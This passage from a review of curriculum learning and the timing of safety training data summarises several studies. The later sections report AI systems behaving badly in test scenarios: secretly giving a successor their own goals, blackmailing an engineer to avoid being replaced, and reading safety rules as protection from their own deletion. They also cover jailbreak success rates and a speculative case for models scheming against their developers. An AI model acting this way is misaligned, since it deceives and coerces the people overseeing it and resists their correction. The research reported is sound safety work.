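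In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) blame this conflict for the disappointing results of earlier curricula. They sorted text from low to high quality rather than from easy to hard, but the same problem arises. Sorted text clearly beat shuffled text at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared under the usual falling rate. They recommend a gentler decline, or averaging the weights of several late versions of the model, which smooths out noise much as a falling rate does. With these changes, sorting improved the average benchmark score by 1.64% in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) and *Puro-2B* (2026) each describe a small open model built with this averaging method, using six late versions.

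The learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs. In one set, a 630-million-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematics. If the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model had a lower error on mathematics when the mathematics came early, mixed with web text, but if the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked better. The lowest errors came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics began and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics.

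*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result from adding curated text in the last tenth of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed high until then and dropped afterwards, but it did slight harm when the rate had been declining along a smooth curve. The very end may be a poor place for good text anyway. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the same high-quality data in different tenths of training and found that, under some learning-rate schedules, the best position was well before the end.

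Zhang and colleagues kept their learning rate constant, which is the most favourable condition for a curriculum, so their gains might shrink in an ordinary training run. By the same reasoning, some of the older failures may be due more to the learning rate than to the order of the text.

### Reading lists for a child-sized corpus

Difficulty ordering seems most likely to work when text is scarce. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the smaller track, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The larger figure is about as much language as a person needs to reach a native level. Entrants have sorted texts by sentence length, vocabulary, and source, with speech to children first and encyclopedias later. *Level Up* (2026) lists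 several kinds of BabyLM curricula that failed to beat the baseline, including some that depend on the model's own state or on a teacher model. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language-processing tasks in the smaller track used a schedule that varied which words the model had to fill in, rather than the order of the texts.

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that the trouble lay in human ideas of difficulty. They first trained a model on shuffled text and used it to score each document z at several points t in training:

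φ_t(z) = g_t(z) · (average of g_t over all documents)

Here g_t(z) is the gradient from document z, scaled to remove the effect of its length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Typical documents score high because learning from them helps with the rest of the corpus, and odd ones score low. The researchers then trained new models on documents in orders based on these scores, for a total of 84 models including the comparisons.

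Many of these orders beat shuffling, some by more than 10 percentage points. Part of the gain probably came from models that did poorly on shuffled text catching up with better ones. On the official BabyLM text, one order raised a model of the RoBERTa type, which learns by filling in hidden words, from 46.6% to 55.3%. A Llama model, which predicts the next word, already scored 54.1% on shuffled text and rose to only 55.4% with that order. Llama's best result, 58.4%, came from an order that ran the other way, from high scores to low. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

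Neither direction won consistently, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that models learn better by starting with easy text. Schoenegger and colleagues think sorting may help because it puts similar documents in the same batch. They attribute their gains to training dynamics rather than to a resemblance to child development. The orders most like schooling, in which the model finished one block of text and never returned to it, did worse overall than orders that went through the whole corpus in every pass. An earlier experiment in *QuRating* (2024) also produced gains in both directions. Ordering text from low to high expertise improved the average task score by 0.6%, and the reverse order improved it by 0.5%, but only the low-to-high order improved prediction of new text.

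### Exercises in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to a school exercise book, because each task has a right answer and often an obvious level of difficulty. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sudoku grids with more and more blanks, arithmetic word problems with more and more steps, and programming tasks graded by how often a GPT model solved them. A mixed schedule drew half of the examples at each stage at random from all levels.

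| Schedule | Sudoku | Word problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Mixed | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye explain the pattern by what happens to the easy levels once the model has moved on. If g_i is the gradient for level i, then the relative transfer from level j to level i is

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

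A value of 1 means a small training step on level j reduces the error on level i as much as a step on level i itself would. A negative value means the step increases the error on level i. In Sudoku, training on the hardest grids kept helping with the easier ones. In the other two tasks, training on the hardest level helped much less with the easier levels, so the model needed to go back to them. Ding and Ye built a schedule that measures the transfer every 25 steps and returns to the levels that get the least help. It came first on all three tasks, with 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%.

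The explanation is plausible and fits the rule in Bengio and colleagues' definition that earlier exercises stay in use. The evidence for it is weak outside Sudoku. The other two test sets have 200 questions each, so the gap between random and easy-to-hard order in programming is only about five questions.

Other fine-tuning experiments have mostly found no benefit from easy-to-hard order. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage on logical reasoning tasks across several model families, whether the models learned by imitating worked answers or from rewards. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tested three models at three training budgets, keeping exposure to each difficulty level equal, and easy-to-hard order never gave the best result on the hard questions. This may be because a pretrained model has little left to learn from the easy questions.

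### A beginning that is too narrow

Easy material is usually also narrow, and a small experiment described on LessWrong shows how that can go wrong. The experimenters trained a tiny network to copy colours through a narrow middle layer, with extra penalties meant to make that layer arrange the colours in a wheel. They started with six colours (red, green, blue and the mixture of each pair), then added the other hues, and finally darker and paler shades. They expected the first six colours to provide a framework for the rest.

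In about a quarter of the runs, the wheel came out crumpled, with colours in the wrong order. The damage happened in the first phase, when the network had only six points to learn from and many arrangements fit them. Later colours then had to fit into a bad arrangement. The crumpling stopped when the network trained on all the colours from the start. But the penalties also changed at the same time, and some of the original ones turned out to have conflicted with each other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order. Learning a colour wheel is also very different from training a language model. Still, this is an example of underdetermination in which an early choice was hard to undo.

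### Knowledge that the model stores but cannot use

The timing of practice questions can matter more than the order of difficulty. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained models on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then tested them with questions about the other half. Models that were trained on a single biography of each person, and on questions only afterwards, could reproduce the biographies but answered very few of the test questions. Models trained on biographies and questions together from the start answered most of the test questions.

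Probes of the activations suggested that the problem arose because the network, given only one biography per person, had tied the employer to the words that came before it in the text rather than to the person's name. Training on several differently worded biographies of each person fixed this, even when the practice questions came after the biographies.

Later work supports early practice in pretrained models too. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on questions and answers before giving it new documents. Its accuracy on questions about those documents was about 18 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the documents first. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, returned to invented biographies and found a long plateau before models began to recall individual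 facts. Training on a smaller group of people first shortened the plateau, so starting with narrow data isn't always harmful.

### Which orders matter

Ordering pretraining text from easy to hard seems to help small models slightly. It speeds up early training and, with a suitable learning rate, may leave a gain of a few percent in models of up to 3 billion parameters. There is little reason to expect a larger benefit in large models, where the effects on stability fade. Three other factors seem to matter more: when good text appears relative to the learning rate schedule, whether earlier material stays in use, and whether practice accompanies reading. The evidence on these also comes mostly from models of a few billion parameters or fewer.

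A developer who wanted to try the honesty curriculum would therefore do better to repeat the definitions throughout training, in many wordings and accompanied by questions, than to worry about whether the history of corruption comes before the dilemmas. The case for introducing values early is separate from the case for introducing easy material early. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, early reflections on moral dilemmas had a larger benefit in the bigger model, whereas the benefit of difficulty order in the Pythia runs was smaller in bigger models.

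## When safety material enters training

In Minder and colleagues' experiment, first-person reflections improved choices on moral dilemmas more when they were introduced early. Experiments on the timing of other kinds of safety material gave less consistent results. In one, waiting a little before starting was often best. In another, a small amount at the very end of base model training had nearly as much effect as ten times that amount spread throughout.

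### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, set out to make a model safe before fine-tuning begins. They scored web text for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5 with two classifiers, and used the higher of the two scores so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then used the harmful text in four ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong.
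- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
- The same dialogues, rewritten as articles in the style of educational web pages, became what Maini and colleagues call moral education.
- Harmful passages received a warning tag, a special marker inserted at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Harmless text never contains the tag.

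The tag is also useful after training. A model that has learned to predict the tag assigns it a probability at every point in a text, and a method called SafeBeam uses that probability to steer the model's answers. SafeBeam works on several unfinished answers at once. At each step, it extends them with likely next tokens, computes the tag's probability after each extension, and discards the half with the highest values. From the rest, it keeps the answers that are most probable according to the model.

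Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they went along with harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After fine-tuning that included examples of refusals, all the models scored close to zero. The difference came back when the researchers fine-tuned the models once more, on school mathematics problems that had nothing to do with safety. These are the rates after that last step:

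| Pretraining text | Harmful requests followed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Warning tags lowered the rate to about 8% when they were present from pretraining on, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning.

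The second row is surprising because removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without such material does not learn how to respond to it. They also say that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, after the refusal dialogues had lowered it by 8.5.

Maini and colleagues describe moral education as a move "from rule-following to reasoning". A refusal rate can't establish that, because it would change in the same way whether the model had learned why some requests are harmful or only a longer list of subjects to avoid. A better test uses requests where these two kinds of learning would lead to different answers, such as the one from the tenant locked out of her own flat. Maini and colleagues tried 300 harmless requests on touchy subjects, and the safety-pretrained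 model was more helpful on them than the ordinary one. This is evidence that the model isn't following the crudest rule, "decline whatever sounds sensitive", but it could still be following many other rules.

### Starting at once or waiting

Maini and colleagues compare their method to childhood, in which adults first shield children from violence and injustice and later discuss them in the classroom. They did not test when to introduce safety material. Researchers tested this in a follow-up experiment with the same kinds of material, again using models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained with the safety material from the start. Two others were trained on only harmless text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then switched to the mixture with safety material. A fourth was trained on only harmless text throughout.

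The fourth model was the least safe as a base model, which agrees with the earlier result. Among the others, the best starting point depended on whether the model produced its answers with SafeBeam or with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones without using the tag.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
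| Base model | After 20% or 60% | At once |
| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | At once |
| After further tuning on mathematics | After 20% | At once |
| Under an automated jailbreak attack | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |

The first three rows have a fairly natural explanation. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the warning tag, and a model trained on the tag from the beginning has had the most practice at predicting it. With ordinary sampling, the answer depends on what the model outputs by default. The researchers suggest that a period of training on harmless general text gives the model a more durable foundation, though they didn't test this separately. The last row doesn't fit this explanation, because SafeBeam did better against attacks when the tags were introduced later.

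The researchers also acknowledge that starting earlier means training on more safety material, because the mixture lasted for 600 billion tokens in one model, 480 billion in another and 240 billion in the one that started last. With SafeBeam, the benefit of starting at once may therefore come from the number of tags rather than the timing. With ordinary sampling, the model that started at once trained on the most safety material but was not the safest, so a larger quantity can't explain why waiting helped, unless a model can have too much of this material. Fixing the total amount of safety material, and packing it more densely into the later starts, would make the experiment much easier to interpret. Minder and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both of their models the same tokens.

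Introducing safety material early in training had little effect on how often the model refused harmless requests under ordinary sampling, and if anything reduced these refusals slightly. With SafeBeam, introducing it early made these refusals slightly more common, but the answers the model did give were more helpful.

The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the models' final-layer activations, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, and tested how well it could tell the two kinds apart in new texts. The probe separated them more cleanly the earlier the safety material began. This effect was slight without warning tags and pronounced with them, which is expected, since a model has to recognise harmful text to predict where the tags will be.

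Comparing a model's probe results with its answers shows more about what it has understood than either does alone. The probe separated safe from harmful text most clearly in the model that received safety material from the start, but that model's answers were not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can therefore encode the distinction in its activations without acting on it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the texts, so the probe measures agreement with those labels, which may not reflect the definition of harm the developers intended.

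### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues added a different kind of safety material. Web text contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model trained on this writing learns to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behaves that way when told it is one. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

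To test the idea, researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on the ordinary corpus. For another, they filtered out most of the text about AI, which removed about 9% of the corpus, and replaced it with other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes decision, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, stories and film plots. Many of those about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers the bad option and decides against it.

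The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents to match each article-based scenario, but none for the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

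| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column matters most, because a model could do well on the article questions by having read thousands of documents about nearly the same situations. Documents about well-behaved AI clearly improved results on the textbook questions, while documents about badly behaved AI made no difference to them. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse therefore comes mainly from the filtering result.

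Filtering helped here, whereas removing harmful text made Maini and colleagues' models less safe. The two experiments removed different material and used different tests. A model can pick the honest one of two options without having read about scheming machines, but refusing a dangerous request may well depend on recognising what makes it dangerous. In both experiments, though, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

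All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on about 2 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about well-behaved AI. Even the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

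The fine-tuning slightly increased the best model's share of bad choices. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in fine-tuning, which were mostly about users asking for something harmful, and the scenarios, which are about an AI system pursuing its own goals.

#### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the documents about well-behaved AI appeared only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it, half of which came from synthetic documents. In base models, adding the documents late had a larger effect than spreading them throughout training. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them throughout made the bad choice 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only at the very end. They trained one model per condition, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

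The model that read safety documents throughout training saw about eleven times as many tokens of them as the model that started late. This makes the late result more impressive, but also harder to reconcile with the advantage that Minder and colleagues found for early reflections. One possible reason is that the tests differed in how closely they resembled the training material. The synthetic documents describe AI systems making the same kinds of decision as those in the scenarios, so the model does not have to generalise much, whereas the reflections were comments on ordinary web pages and the dilemmas were unlike anything in the training.

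Developers can apply the late method to a base model they already have, and try again if it fails. Each full pretraining run, by contrast, took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Adding the documents late also reduced ability slightly less than including them throughout. The average score on seven capability tests was 49% with the ordinary corpus, 47% with late documents and 45% with documents throughout. The last model lost 11 points on both a science test and a test of physical common sense, although random variation between runs could account for some of that.

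The effect survived further fine-tuning on harmless material, but it did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. A choice between two prepared options is also weak evidence of the rule behind it, because "do what is right", "do what the developers would approve of" and "choose the option that sounds more dutiful" would give the same answer to most of these questions.

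### Whether such documents could backfire

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* describes a possible problem that these tests couldn't detect. The post, which calls its argument speculative, suggests that adding synthetic documents may work well for moderately capable models but go wrong for more capable ones in ways that are hard to notice.

The documents are fabricated and describe events that nothing else in the corpus mentions. Language models are good at working out where a text comes from, and earlier research suggests that they give less weight to documents that look unreliable. The author argues that a capable model might therefore come to represent the synthetic documents as an attempt to shape it. It would then need a personality that fits this discovery, and fiction offers one in the child who rebels after finding out that their parents hid the world from them.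 A model that took on this "rebel kid" role might scheme against its developers because they tried to make it trustworthy. The author would prefer honest training material, such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for the model to follow without trying to change its beliefs about the world.

One commenter, who seems to belong to the group behind the synthetic documents, replied that there is no empirical evidence for this. To the commenter, a model that starts fine-tuning with good dispositions seemed less likely to resent its earlier training than a model without them is to resent the fine-tuning. Developers also wouldn't have to deceive the model, because they could say in the training text that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. The commenter doubted that this would weaken the effect. The author agreed that adding such an explanation would take little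 effort and be worth doing.

The commenter also cited later research in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether models absorbed its content. The author replied that implanted beliefs in the same research were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that the models were trained on about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with the 11 billion Tice and colleagues used. Nobody in the discussion knew of a good study at the larger scale.

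Another objection is that a model could resent the documents while reading them only if it understood its own situation during pretraining, which this commenter doesn't expect even from much more capable models. If the model works out the truth later, the documents will already have given fine-tuning a good starting point. By then it will also have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to single these documents out. The author conceded that a base model has no settled personality that could object, but thinks the personality that emerges in fine-tuning may draw on what remains from pretraining. The author also considers synthetic text that teaches a skill different in kind from synthetic text that seems to report real events.

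That last distinction seems to be the strongest part of the case. An invented news report about an honest AI system makes a false claim about the world, while an algebra practice problem does not. The distinction applies less to Maini and colleagues' rewritten texts, which are meant to keep the facts of the original, and hardly at all to their warning tags. The rest of the argument has many steps and no measurements to support it. The proposal to label the stories as synthetic is the easiest part to test, by training one model with the labels and one without, then comparing their behavior and their descriptions of their own training.

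### From easy pairs to hard ones

Developers can also choose the order of safety material within fine-tuning. This material usually consists of preference pairs, each with a request, a safe response and an unsafe one. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted such pairs from easy to hard to see whether this would make safety training more robust.

The researchers first had to clean their data. In one of two widely used datasets, the preferred response was unsafe in 82% of pairs, because annotators had only marked the safer of two bad answers. In the other, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. When a user asked for a senator's home address, for example, the rejected response refused to give it. A model trained on that pair would learn to prefer compliance. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs remained after cleaning.

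#### The difficulty score

The score depends on the model. For each request, the model writes its own response before any training on the pairs. A small encoder then turns this response, the safe one and the unsafe one into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the score is

m = cos(own, safe) − cos(own, unsafe)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. If the model's response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, then m = 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are the other way round, m = −0.5 and the pair is hard, because the model has to abandon what it would have said.

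#### Three stages and a moving reference

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization, usually shortened to DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, the reference model. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference gives to it, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(safe) / π_ref(safe)) − log(π(unsafe) / π_ref(unsafe)) ] )

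The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model is held to the reference model. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more probable, and the unsafe response less probable, than under the reference model.

Kumar and colleagues divide the sorted pairs into three equal groups and train on one group per stage, starting with the easiest. Within a stage, the pool of pairs available for training grows with time. After t of the stage's T steps, it contains the easiest fraction

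c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀² )

of the group, with c₀ = 0.01. The pool therefore starts with the easiest 1% of the group, reaches half of it a quarter of the way through the stage, and takes in the hardest pairs more and more slowly. When a stage ends, the current model becomes the reference for the next. They call the whole method Staged-Competence.

Under Bengio and colleagues' 2009 definition, this is a curriculum within each stage but not across stages, because training permanently drops the easier groups.

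#### Gains and ablations

The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Other developers had removed the models' built-in refusals. The researchers trained each version three times. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses, averaged over three sets of requests that differ from the training material.

| Method | Reference model | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
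|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs (standard) | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Strict easy-to-hard order | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool, one stage | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, shuffled within each | Updated | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Updated | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The average success rate across five kinds of jailbreak attack fell from 37.4% with shuffled pairs to 20.9%. Needless refusals stayed close to zero, and scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 1 to 3 points.

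The growing pool accounts for most of the gain, and combining stages with an updated reference adds to it. The reason is less clear. At the start of each stage, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket in the loss is zero and the method makes large updates again. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and unsafe responses jump at these points, and attribute this to the harder pairs. But the jump might also occur if pairs were assigned to the three stages at random, which none of their five methods does. They also didn't try the reverse order, which sometimes worked just as well in pretraining experiments.

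They also report that the method helps most with kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. The rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for these kinds, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for the common ones. The drop for rare kinds is larger in percentage points, but both rates fell by about three quarters. This is still a good result, because the improvement carries over in full to rare kinds of harm. Accuracy on held-out pairs like those in training rose by only 1 to 3 points, so a developer who tested the models only on such pairs would have seen little reason to prefer one order over another.

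Training on three quarters of the pairs with Staged-Competence worked at least as well as training on all of them with the standard method, in single runs on two of the models. The benefit also grew with model size in the Qwen family, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion, again in single runs. On a larger and noisier set of pairs, the gain was 35 points for Qwen but under 7 for Llama, which still gave harmful responses to about two thirds of the requests.

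Most developers, however, would not start from a model whose refusals had been removed. When Kumar and colleagues used the original versions of the three models, the standard method already kept harmful responses below 7% on every set of requests, and the curriculum improved on that by at most 2.9 points.

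## Teaching principles before examples

Most safety training consists of examples, like the preference pairs that Kumar and colleagues sorted by difficulty, and any set of examples is consistent with several rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried giving the model the reasons first. During midtraining, the model reads synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's description of how it should behave and why. The documents look like memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies. The model then trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

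### The cheese experiment

Suppose a developer wants a model to favour things that are affordable and easy to get, but the only training data are chats in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The chats fit the intended value, but they fit a fondness for American things equally well, and they also fit a taste in cheese that reflects no broader value.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs for this situation, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. They tested the models on subjects the conversations didn't cover. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic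 and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

The examples are still ambiguous with this method. As with 68 + 57, they leave the answer open, so the network's starting weights help to decide it, and the documents change those weights. A plausible explanation is that the network already connects cream cheese with one of the two values when fine-tuning begins, so strengthening the preference strengthens that value too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that including both in the same documents isn't enough, which fits this explanation.

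Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed, and set a stricter standard. Documents that praise America might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. If the documents really change what the model learns from the cheese, then documents and cheese together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Let T(d, c) be the strength of the value, where d is 1 if the model read the documents and c is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The condition is

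T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0) > 0

For example, if the score is 0.40 with neither and 0.50 with either one alone, adding the two gains gives an expected score of 0.60 with both. If the actual score were 0.75, the extra 0.15 would come from combining them.

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. The Llama model had the largest effect for the pro-American documents (0.16) and none for the affordability documents, whereas Mistral's Nemo model showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of this variation is probably noise. Still, a developer could not count on the effect appearing in a particular model.

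### An agent about to lose its job

For a more serious test, Li and colleagues used scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. A model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that another AI system will soon replace it. In the best-known version, it also learns that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 would often attempt blackmail in this situation, and notes that the company tested 16 models. In other versions, the model can leak company secrets or endanger an employee. Anthropic deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and reported that they preferred ethical ways when they had them.

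Li and colleagues wrote a spec for this problem. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a system with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations that followed were single question-and-answer exchanges, with no emails or tools.

They compared the full method with baselines trained on the demonstrations alone. The stronger baseline included written reasoning in each demonstration, as in the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took a harmful action. Baines and colleagues repeated the measurements, and their figures appear beside the originals.

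| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result holds up, though the documents helped one model far more than the other. In Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the harmful behaviour, and the documents lowered its rate by only 3 more points in the repeated measurements.

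Li and colleagues then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the documents themselves as training data. With the most demonstrations, Qwen3 did as well on reasoned demonstrations alone as with the full method, and both results were close to zero. Perhaps enough good demonstrations can replace the documents, or perhaps the test is too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

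The tests of harmful behaviour also followed the principles-first order less strictly than the cheese experiment, because they began with finished chat models. In the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explains that the team wanted to know whether the method would help models already in use. A commenter had argued that the spec should come before a model has any concept of itself, since a model with an identity might only pretend to accept it. The Qwen results can't show whether the commenter was right, because both models already had an identity as assistants.

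### Rules, reasons and subrules

Some developers favour specs made of clear rules, while others favour explaining values so that the model can use judgement where no rule applies. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. Training used the same amount of text for all three.

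Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

In one kind of misuse that The Decoder describes, a model with a rule to prevent irreversible actions counts its own deletion as one. Kripke's sceptic reinterprets words in much the same way. The rule doesn't specify whether deleting an AI system counts, and a subrule would help only if its author had thought of that case. Someone who knows that the rule exists to let people correct their mistakes can see that it doesn't protect the AI system from those people.

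This is good evidence that reasons narrow how a model interprets a rule. It doesn't show that reasons can replace detail, since subrules also helped. The Decoder reports that in the same project, concrete guidance worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human.

### Anthropic's use of reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published three days after Li and colleagues' post, describes how Anthropic used related methods on its own models. The researchers first trained on situations like those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only responses in which the system declined to act unethically. The table shows the effect on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

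| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The responses in the second row all showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the test, but they had little effect. Responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better.

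The last row is more surprising, because the dilemma belongs to the user and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The quality of such answers mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, harmful actions rose to 19%.

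The advice data also generalised better. On an older automated assessment of a wide range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on scenarios like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. The two models differ in many other ways, but Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on data that resembles a test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

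The advice is closer to the test than its format suggests. To produce it, the researchers gave a language model a summary of the problem (the AI system would take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. Li and colleagues' spec likewise discusses fear of termination, which is the subject of their test. In both projects, the model had to apply a lesson from conversation to its actions, but it did not have to work out the lesson itself.

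#### Constitution documents and stories

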